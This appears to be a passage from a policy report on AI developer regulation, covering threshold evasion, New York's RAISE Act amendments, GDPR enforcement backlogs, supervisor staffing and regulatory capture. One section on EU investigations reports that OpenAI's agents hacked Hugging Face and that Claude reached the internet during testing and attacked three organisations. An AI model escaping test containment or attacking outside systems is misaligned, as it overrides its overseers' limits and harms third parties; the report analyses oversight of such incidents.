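The tests based on control are the most useful for a threshold because an authority can apply them before any harm occurs, whereas veil piercing usually comes up in a lawsuit, after somebody has lost money.

Much can depend on how a law is worded. New York counts anyone who controls another company "directly or indirectly". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Obernolte, defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or shares a controller through one. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. A company's lawyers could rely on that literal reading, though a court might well read the definition more broadly.

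The bill is better at stopping firms from using timing or accounting to stay below the threshold. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the preceding 36 months, and it repeats the test on the first day of every month. The start-up in the earlier examples, whose training runs cost about $225 million each, would cross the spending threshold with its fifth run in three years, even if it spent less than $1 billion each year. Spending counts however the company records it, so treating a cost as a long-term investment would not help the company avoid the threshold.

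### The distillation clause that New York dropped

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation. The first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million.

At the chip prices assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would cost about $7 million to train. If its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and given it similar abilities, it would have counted as a frontier model.

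The clause was narrower than it looks, because the act's duties fell only on a developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that made one distilled model for $7 million would have had no duties under the act, and would have needed to make 15 such models to pass $100 million. The clause mainly stopped the largest companies from treating their own small models as exempt.

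The distillation rule also left ways around it. The $5 million threshold counted only the cost of the final training run, not the cost of generating the larger model's outputs. The definition covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model learns from examples, and arguably missed reinforcement learning with a large model as the judge. The larger model also had to have passed 10^26 operations itself, so a developer that distilled a model and then distilled the result again could argue that the last model fell outside the definition.

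Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, with an agreement that the legislature would amend it. Klahre (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, expected the amendments to replace the $100 million spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments did so and also removed the distillation clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' laws as identical in scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Matching California is the most likely reason for the change, and it spares developers from working with two definitions.

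The final text still adds up all the training that a developer applies to an existing model, but a distilled model normally counts as a new model, so its total starts from zero. A company with $50 billion in revenue can therefore release a distilled model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations without publishing the report required for a frontier model, even though such companies are the best able to afford it.

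New York's rewrite removed another safeguard. Under the first version, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the developer's duties. The final version defines a developer as whoever trained the model or began to train it, so a buyer that has trained nothing may have no duties for the model it sells.

### Would evasion be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that companies might try to divide their research spending among several entities, but think the law could deal with it. They argue that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and that bad-faith evasion by such firms would be "particularly obvious".

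This is mostly right for corporate splitting. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips and employs well-known researchers cannot quietly split into four unrelated companies, because suppliers, investors and former employees would notice. An authority with a control test could act on what they told it.

But the firms with the most reason to evade a threshold are those close to it, which may not be at the frontier. Anthropic spends about ten times the proposed $1 billion threshold on compute in a single quarter, so it has nothing to gain from hiding 5% of its costs. A company that spends $1.1 billion a year has much more to gain and attracts less attention. There will be more such firms as training gets cheaper, which will weaken the reply.

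Even when a firm avoids a threshold or a supervisor openly, an authority can act only if the law gives it something to enforce. Everyone could see Countrywide change supervisors, and the new supervisor approved the move. Distillation is just as visible when a company advertises a "mini" version of its best model, and it is legal under New York's final law.

The reply is weakest for compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold, and that regulators would then have to audit training practices. Outsiders can often see that a company has a large data centre, but they cannot tell whether a particular training run used 9.8 × 10^25 operations or 1.02 × 10^26.

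Cloud companies' billing records would help, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable now because they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. However, each company's records cover only its own services, and they miss developers that own their data centres. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it does worse when a developer spreads training across several providers. An official would need the developer's own training logs to check a compute count close to the threshold. New York's act does not expressly let the state's AI office demand these logs, though the office may be able to require more reporting through its rules.

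## What data-protection enforcement shows about supervisor capacity

An official with a right to see a developer's training logs still needs the time to read them and the skill to notice what is missing. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data, from sole traders to Meta. Its enforcement provides more than eight years of evidence of what happens when a supervisor with wide discretion is short of time and skill.

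The GDPR has few size thresholds, and many of its duties depend on risk. For example, an organisation must report a data breach only if the breach puts people at risk. National authorities decide which organisations to investigate, whether to fine those that break the law, and how large the fine should be.

### A lead authority for each company

A company that works in several European countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment, known as its lead authority. Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and X all have their main establishment in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has received 2,189 cross-border complaints since 2018 and taken the lead on 1,927 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). People in other countries lodged about two-thirds of those with another authority, which passed them to the Irish commission.

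The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object, it must change the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together and can overrule the lead authority. The Board's *Clarity in action* (2026) sets out these steps.

The Board used this power in a case against WhatsApp. In December 2020 the Irish authority circulated a draft decision that the company had not explained clearly enough how it used people's data, and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*, 2021). Eight authorities objected, and Ireland referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021 (Data Protection Commission, 2022). The Board told the Irish authority to raise the fine, which became €225 million. The law firm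 Pinsent Masons attributes €90 million of this to an additional breach the Board found. The remaining €135 million was 2.7 times the top of the range Ireland had proposed.

This kind of review can correct a draft that is too lenient, but it can't correct a decision not to investigate, because then the other authorities have no draft to object to. They can still take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months. In its December 2022 decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the Board also told the Irish authority to investigate further. The Irish authority challenged this in court, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

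### More work coming in than going out

The GDPR requires governments to give data-protection authorities the staff and money they need. In 2022 and 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 officials from authorities in all 27 member states. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that most of the problems they described resulted from insufficient resources, and that the gaps had not narrowed enough since its studies of 2010 and 2014. Newer authorities and those in small countries tended to be worse off. FRA did not check what the officials said, and they may have an incentive to overstate shortages because they would benefit from larger budgets.

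The Irish authority's own figures for 2025 support them. It had 295 staff at the end of the year and €29 million in funding, and it fell behind in all three kinds of work in the table.

| Irish authority, 2025 | Received | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 | 11,734 |
| Cases that became formal complaints | 3,385 | 2,569 |
| Cross-border complaints with Ireland in the lead | 315 | 208 |

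New cases rose by almost half in a year. Many people used AI to write their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. About 42% of complaints were about people's requests to see their own data, and many of these began with a dispute with an employer or poor customer service. The authority can't set such complaints aside to concentrate on Meta, because the GDPR requires it to handle each one to an appropriate extent.

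Organisations also sent it 6,521 reports of data breaches. Half involved correspondence sent to the wrong person, and 55% posed little or no risk. An AI office that defined incidents more broadly than New York does might have to sort through many reports like these.

The authority issued ten final decisions in 2025 and ended the year with 87 formal inquiries open. At that rate, it would need almost nine years to finish them, even if it opened no more. In October 2019, it began an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory. It completed its investigation reports in March 2021 but didn't issue a draft decision until December 2025. In another case, someone asked Meta for their data in 2018. The authority produced a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court that December.

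Companies cause some of this delay. During an inquiry into whether TikTok had sent Europeans' data to China, the company told the authority that it did not store the data on Chinese servers. In April 2025, after the other authorities had received the draft decision, TikTok admitted that it had stored some there. The authority fined it €530 million for giving staff in China remote access to the data, then opened another inquiry into the storage. A supervisor with more technical staff might have found this data without TikTok's admission.

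Fines can also take years to collect. In 2025 the Irish authority imposed €530.8 million in fines and collected €125,000. Irish courts must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it, and TikTok has appealed its fine. The EU's highest court did not rule until February 2026 on whether WhatsApp's challenge to the Board's July 2021 decision was admissible.

Authorities in other countries use the same powers very differently, as figures from the EDPB show.

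| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

The Board's report gives two totals for fines in Europe, €1.146 billion and €1.161 billion. Ireland and France imposed only 88 of about 2,160 fines, but those made up nearly nine-tenths of either total. Ireland has the companies that can pay €530 million, so the table doesn't show that its authority is stricter or that Slovakia's works harder. Authorities have also counted their work in different ways, and the Board has begun a project to align their methods.

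### The Irish authority's defence

The Irish authority has complained of an "(unfair) narrative" about its record, in correspondence quoted in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The authority then had 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work. At its average cost per employee, the €10 million increase it wanted would pay for about 100 more people.

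The Irish authority has also concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints on which it leads and has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. The other authorities accepted its TikTok decision without a referral to the Board. Mondaq reports that the Board made no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, and attributes this to growing consensus. NOYB, a privacy campaign group, sued the Irish authority for allegedly failing to investigate parts of three complaints, but withdrew the case in January 2025 and agreed to contribute to the authority's costs.

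The shortage of staff is a good explanation for the delays, but it doesn't explain the WhatsApp draft, because proposing a fine of €225 million takes no more people than proposing one of €50 million. Eight other authorities read the same file and thought the Irish authority had been too lenient. More staff would reduce the delays but would not necessarily make the decisions stricter.

### Deadlines without more staff

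The EU has since adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border cases. It sets a 15-month deadline for investigations, with 12 more months for particularly complex cases, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Simpler cases have a 12-month deadline. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes a quick route for settling complaints early and a shared electronic file, which should give other authorities better information when they raise doubts. The rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

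A deadline doesn't add any staff. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the number of open cases L, the number finished each year λ, and the average time each takes in years W are related by

L = λ × W.

Ireland's data protection authority had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025. If that number stayed constant, the authority would have to complete about 42 a year (53 / 1.25) to finish each in 15 months, or about 24 a year to finish each in 27 months. In 2025 it issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases, and six of those concerned a single person's complaint.

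The authority could also meet the deadlines by opening fewer inquiries. At seven decisions a year, it could have only about nine open at once under the 15-month limit, or 16 under the 27-month limit. The regulation might therefore lead an understaffed authority to choose fewer or easier cases. That could be an improvement if it dropped the least important cases, but people outside the authority would find it hard to tell whether it had.

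### Small organisations under a law for everyone

The GDPR has one well-known size threshold, which exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process personal data. But they lose the exemption if the processing is more than occasional, which it is at almost any business with a payroll or a customer list. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold to 750 employees and requiring records from organisations below it only for high-risk processing. That July the Board gave an opinion on the proposal, supporting lighter paperwork in general, provided that people keep the same protection.

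Economists have found signs that the GDPR hurt small businesses. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors and were more likely to keep the largest ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, although this overall effect had faded by the end of 2018.

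Neither result measures what people gained in privacy, and some of the lost apps may have collected data that users would rather have kept. Inspections of small firms can hardly have caused these effects. In 2025 the Irish authority made 13 visits to organisations that had ignored a complaint or a request, including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Most small firms bear the cost of complying with the law without ever meeting a supervisor. Only the law can exempt them from its duties, even if a lenient supervisor spares them fines and inspections. This is an argument for defining in the statute which firms are covered, even when a supervisor decides how closely to oversee them.

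### How many people oversee AI developers

The AI Act avoids the lead-authority problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission itself enforces the duties of their developers. A developer gains nothing by moving its European headquarters to a country with an overstretched authority. But the Commission must do all the work, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

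New York's AI office has many tasks for its size. It must register developers, receive their reports, publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models, and recommend changes to the RAISE Act, according to Spangler. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes reports that the Attorney General's separate unit had a leader but was still hiring in November 2026, and that it will also help investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office and draft policy proposals.

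California has not set up a dedicated AI supervisor under SB 53. Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The Attorney General enforces the penalties.

No authority has published a count of the developers it covers, so any figure for staff per developer is a rough estimate. The table is based on an assumed 10 to 30 developers with models above the EU's threshold. For New York, it is based on an assumed five to ten large frontier developers, the number of American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier. The thrifts that Kandrac and Schlusche studied provide a comparison.

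| Supervisor | Staff | Firms | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation unit, July 2026 | 36 | 10 to 30 (assumed) | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| New York's AI office, September 2026 | 1 full-time | 5 to 10 (assumed) | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Thrift supervisors, normal minimum in the later 1980s | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Thrift supervisors after the 1983 office move | 2 | Almost 500 | 0.004 |

The EU figure overstates capacity by counting all 36 people as working full-time on covered developers, but it also omits help from the rest of the Commission. New York's figure omits part-time help from the rest of the financial regulator, and will rise as the office hires. Both AI supervisors have more people per firm than the thrift supervisors had after the move, but a leading AI laboratory is far larger and more complicated than a Texas thrift. When Silicon Valley Bank crossed its threshold, the San Francisco Fed asked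 for 12 more examiners for that one bank.

Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the European Data Protection Board's secretariat, was asked what advice she would give herself in 2018, when the secretariat was new. She said to "start bigger", above all in requests for staff. Cautious early requests had left the secretariat with too few people for its growing workload.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

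The EU's unit may soon have its first major cases. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. People interviewed by Bloomberg said it is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

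The supervisor will first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could therefore contest coverage first, as MetLife did.

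Five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, the Commission had not opened a formal case. That is a short delay by the standards of data protection. In April 2025 the Irish authority began an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used people's public posts to train its Grok models, and was still gathering information at the end of the year. But five months is a long time compared with how quickly developers replace their models.

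The cases could also take people away from routine oversight. If each investigation occupied six people, a third of the EU's unit would be working on past incidents at two companies. The remaining 24 would have to read every other developer's notifications, test new models and look for developers that had failed to notify the Commission.

### Dividing a supervisor's hours

Bank supervisors also have to divide limited hours. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) estimated how Federal Reserve supervisors do this by fitting a model to their working hours. The supervisors in the model divide a fixed number of hours among banks to reduce risk, and they care more about some banks than others.

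They found that supervision reduced risk and had large economies of scale, so a bank ten times as big didn't need ten times the hours. Supervisors nevertheless gave large banks extra weight, especially after 2008, when they shifted hours towards those banks. This raised the average risk across all banks, but it could still have been the right choice, because that average counts a small bank's failure as heavily as a large one's. The limit on hours was tightest around the financial crisis, when an extra hour was worth most.

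A simple model with invented numbers shows why a supervisor shouldn't give nearly all its time to the most dangerous firm. Suppose a developer's expected harm is D / h, where h is the hours of supervision it gets and D measures how dangerous it is. An extra hour then prevents about D / h² of harm. Total expected harm is lowest when an extra hour would prevent the same amount at every developer, which makes h proportional to the square root of D. The table applies this to one large developer with a D of 100 and 25 small ones with a D of 1 each.

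| Way of dividing 350 hours | Hours for the large developer | Hours for each small developer | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the square root of danger | 100 | 10 | 3.5 |
| In proportion to danger | 280 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Equally | 13.5 | 13.5 | 9.3 |

The large developer is a hundred times as dangerous as a small one but should get only ten times as many supervisory hours, because the first few hours at any firm achieve the most. In this example, giving it a hundred times as many hours works no better than giving every firm the same number. If the supervisor lost half its hours and divided the rest in the best way, expected harm would double to 7.

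The result depends on returns diminishing in this particular way and on the supervisor knowing how dangerous each developer is. It also fails when there are too many firms. With 18,000 small developers instead of 25, the formula would give each about 70 seconds. Nobody can examine a model in that time, so the supervisor would have to ignore most of the small developers and find some way to choose which ones to examine.

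### The threshold sets the caseload

With a compute threshold, some of that selection happens before the supervisor starts. The GDPR has no equivalent, so anyone with a grievance can add to the Irish authority's workload. Under the AI Act, the choice of threshold largely determines how many models each member of the Commission's staff must cover. The next table divides the 36 people by the number of models above each threshold, as recorded or forecast in Epoch AI's data.

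| Threshold | Models, April 2025 | Staff per model | Median forecast, end of 2028 | Staff per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 1.2 | 165 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 18 | 81 | 0.44 |

Raising the threshold tenfold would have given the unit 15 times as many people per model in 2025, but by the end of 2028 it would give only about twice as many. These ratios exaggerate the strain, because one developer's models have much in common and old ones need less attention. Even so, a single increase would not solve a staff shortage for long.

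A higher threshold also makes the supervisor's figures look better without making anybody safer. Legislators who set a threshold to match the staff available should at least recognise that they are rationing attention. They could keep the lower threshold for registration and incident reports, which need less staff time, and save full evaluations for models above the higher one.

### Levies, auditors and shared tests

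The Irish authority gets its money from the national budget and hands over the fines it collects, so it must compete with hospitals and schools for each budget increase. New York avoids this by charging large developers a levy. An office of 100 people at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

Even with enough money, the office has to find qualified staff. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the laboratories they would examine can pay them far more than a government usually does.

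Outside auditors can do some of this work at the developer's expense, as Illinois will require from 2028. If an annual audit takes 300 working days and an official needs 15 days to review it, an official who works 220 days a year could cover about 14 developers. Doing a single audit directly would take that official more than a year. Relying on outside audits works only if officials can recognise a bad one, so the office would still need technical staff and would have to repeat some of the tests itself.

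Supervisors can also share the work. The European Data Protection Board pays outside experts to write guidance and build tools for the national authorities. One tool, which the Board has published for anyone to use, checks whether a website complies with the law, and its newest version lets colleagues share their audits. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations respond to requests to delete personal data and received answers from 764 of them.

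Sharing test results should save even more in AI, because the EU and the American states will often examine the same few models. If four authorities each spent 50 days testing one model, they would use 200 days. If one of them ran the tests and all four spent five days studying the results, they would use 70. They would first need legal permission to exchange confidential results, and a weakness in the shared test would mislead all four. They could spend some of the 130 days saved on a different test of the same model.

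## Capture of the line and capture of the supervisor

A supervisor with plenty of staff can still be too lenient with the companies it oversees. Eight authorities thought Ireland's supervisor was too lenient when it proposed a fine for WhatsApp. A legislature can also set a threshold where the largest companies want it. Lenient supervision and such a threshold may both be cases of regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement are bent towards the interests of the regulated firms.

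Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A company that persuades legislators to fix a badly drafted clause therefore hasn't engaged in capture. Both conditions are hard to prove, because people disagree about the public interest and companies do much of their persuading in private.

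### Stigler's argument

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get the kind that suits them. In the classic case, an established firm uses strict rules to keep out competitors. According to a summary of the argument by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, small, organised groups win such rules by lobbying the legislators who oversee their industry.

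An example shows why small groups have the advantage in lobbying. Suppose a safety duty costs each of five developers $40 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 30 million people. The public gains $300 million and the companies lose $200 million, so the duty is worth having. But each company would profit from spending up to $40 million to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a benefit worth $10.

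Lobbying is only one route to capture. An official may be lenient in the hope of a job with the company later. An authority may depend on a company for the facts it needs to judge that company. Even when no one offers them anything, officials may come to see problems as the industry does because they have similar backgrounds or admire its executives.

### Job moves between banks and regulators

Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) describes two views of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. Critics think it distorts regulators' decisions in favour of banks, while others think it helps agencies attract skilled people.

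Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied these moves using the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. About a tenth of the people in the sample moved between regulators and the private sector each year, according to the economist John Cochrane (2014). Lucca and colleagues found that more people both left and joined regulation when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was weak.

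They think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation better. Banks under strict enforcement want to hire people who understand the rules, so regulators gain by becoming experts in them. However, this could give regulators a reason to prefer complicated rules. The data also can't show whether a particular examiner did a favour for a particular bank. But Agarwal and colleagues, who compared state and federal examiners, also found no sign that hopes of a job made examiners lenient, so the evidence for this route is weaker than commonly assumed.

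### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed what the Federal Reserve Bank of New York should learn from the financial crisis. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim reported that a number of people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", and that as a result supervisors had looked less aggressively for problems and followed up less forcefully.

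In a footnote, Beim quoted one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation from the report. He thought they were embarrassed, and he refused.

Three weeks is probably too short a time to start seeking a job at a bank, so the remark suggests a shared outlook more than a bargain. Beim also described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly, so some of the deference may have come from fear of making a mistake, which also slowed the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank. The report is based on opinions collected after a disaster and does not measure how often deference changed a decision.

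Five years later, former employees made new complaints about the New York Fed's examination teams. In *Senate Hearing 113-570* (2014), a senator said the reports suggested that it was "back to business as usual" there.

### How New York's threshold changed

The people who write a fixed threshold can defer to industry, even if applying it takes no discretion. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Two others brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act.

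New York's RAISE Act provides a fuller record, because anyone can compare its successive texts. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before they passed the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's governor can negotiate changes after a bill has passed, and that December Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

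The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the governor's proposal as the press described it, and the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
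| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reporting the theft of a model's weights | If the theft shows an increased risk | Only after harm | Only after death or injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June bill would have imposed all its duties on the start-up in the earlier examples, which has $5 million in revenue and a training run that cost $225 million. The final law imposes only the lower tier's duties on it, with no fine for breaching them. The legislature also dropped the clause on distilled models. It won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

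Some changes made the law stricter. The June bill defined critical harm as killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, while the final law counts risks to more than 50. Frontier developers too small for the main duties now have some duties. The amendments also created the office in the state's financial regulator and the levy that pays for it.

### Did lobbying cause the changes?

Several industry groups wanted to stop the bill altogether. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it before it passed, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). It spent over $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year, as Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…*. Two other groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked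 for a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

A political fund called Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, who was running for Congress. The fund's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that legislators "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

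The bill's supporters were active too, writing 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about it. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from the head of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the bill, and from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future.

In her signing memo, Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). At the signing, she said the law would create a "unified benchmark" with California's, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions.

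The timing and content of the rewrite suggest that lobbying mattered. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the rewrite would remove key provisions the industry opposed. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the political fund had "scared" the governor. But the groups that wanted a veto didn't get one, and copying an existing law is an obvious way to give companies a single set of definitions.

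Accounts of what Tech:NYC wanted also conflict. The American Prospect reported that the group had sought a bill resembling California's, and the group welcomed the alignment with California in a statement (Tech:NYC, 2025). Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than it had asked.

Lobbying in California may have influenced New York's law as well. The San Francisco Public Press found that late changes to SB 53 had cut fines, relaxed reporting and removed outside audits after the industry complained. New York copied the result, including those concessions, regardless of whether anyone had asked for them in Albany.

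Industry influence on the final text is therefore likely, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the text it explains. The loss of the ban on releasing dangerously risky models is the strongest candidate for capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. The shared definitions are a weaker candidate because they also save developers and regulators some work.

### Do large companies want strict rules?

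Stigler's classic case suggests the opposite danger, that the largest AI companies will welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* made this argument against the RAISE Act, warning of "crushing costs on startups". But the June bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so it would not have covered the twelve-person chemistry firm. If full compliance had cost the start-up with the $225 million training run $5 million a year, that would have been about 2% of the cost of the run.

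A company that wanted to burden small rivals would lobby for a lower threshold. The lobbying in Europe that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described was for a higher one, and New York's switch to a revenue threshold exempted more start-ups. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

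The worry is more plausible among the large companies themselves. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors must pay for it too. New York's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring frameworks costs those companies little and puts pressure on any large competitor that has not written one, which may also benefit the public.

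Small firms have more reason to worry in the EU, which has no revenue test to exempt them once cheaper training brings their models over the compute threshold.

### Few companies and scarce experts

An AI supervisor may be easier to capture than a bank supervisor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to rapid change, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources in a few companies. If a state has only five to ten large developers, the same officials will deal with the same few executives for years.

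Higher pay in the private sector makes specialists hard to hire, as von Knebel also notes in a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Evidence from banking suggests they will be hard to keep too. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, but only 64% of those who started in 2008 were. At the later rate, an AI office that hired 20 people would lose about seven within three years. The best-educated bank regulators tended to leave soonest.

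Many staff who left an AI office would probably join the laboratories they had overseen, because few other employers need their skills. One person whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

Dependence on companies for information is harder to measure. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed federal AI rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, although they should have cited more if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control regulators through information.

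But a company can gain more by withholding information than by supplying it, and a withheld test result doesn't appear in a public comment. This kind of control over information came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. New York's office will be exposed to the same problem because it will rely on summaries that developers write themselves.

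Influence over which problems officials consider came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other route. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. But most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees for expertise, not at random, and left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They did the interviews in early 2024, before any of the state laws passed.

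Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they found 249 examples of what they class as capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act's final negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common types were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies breaking existing laws or disputing their meaning. A company can do either without changing a rule, so many of these examples would not meet Wei and colleagues' definition.

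The levy that funds New York's office is probably one of the safer arrangements against capture, because a large AI developer has to pay it for as long as it operates frontier models in the state. Countrywide, by contrast, was able to take its fees to a more lenient supervisor. A large developer could still press the governor to keep the office's budget small.

### Safeguards

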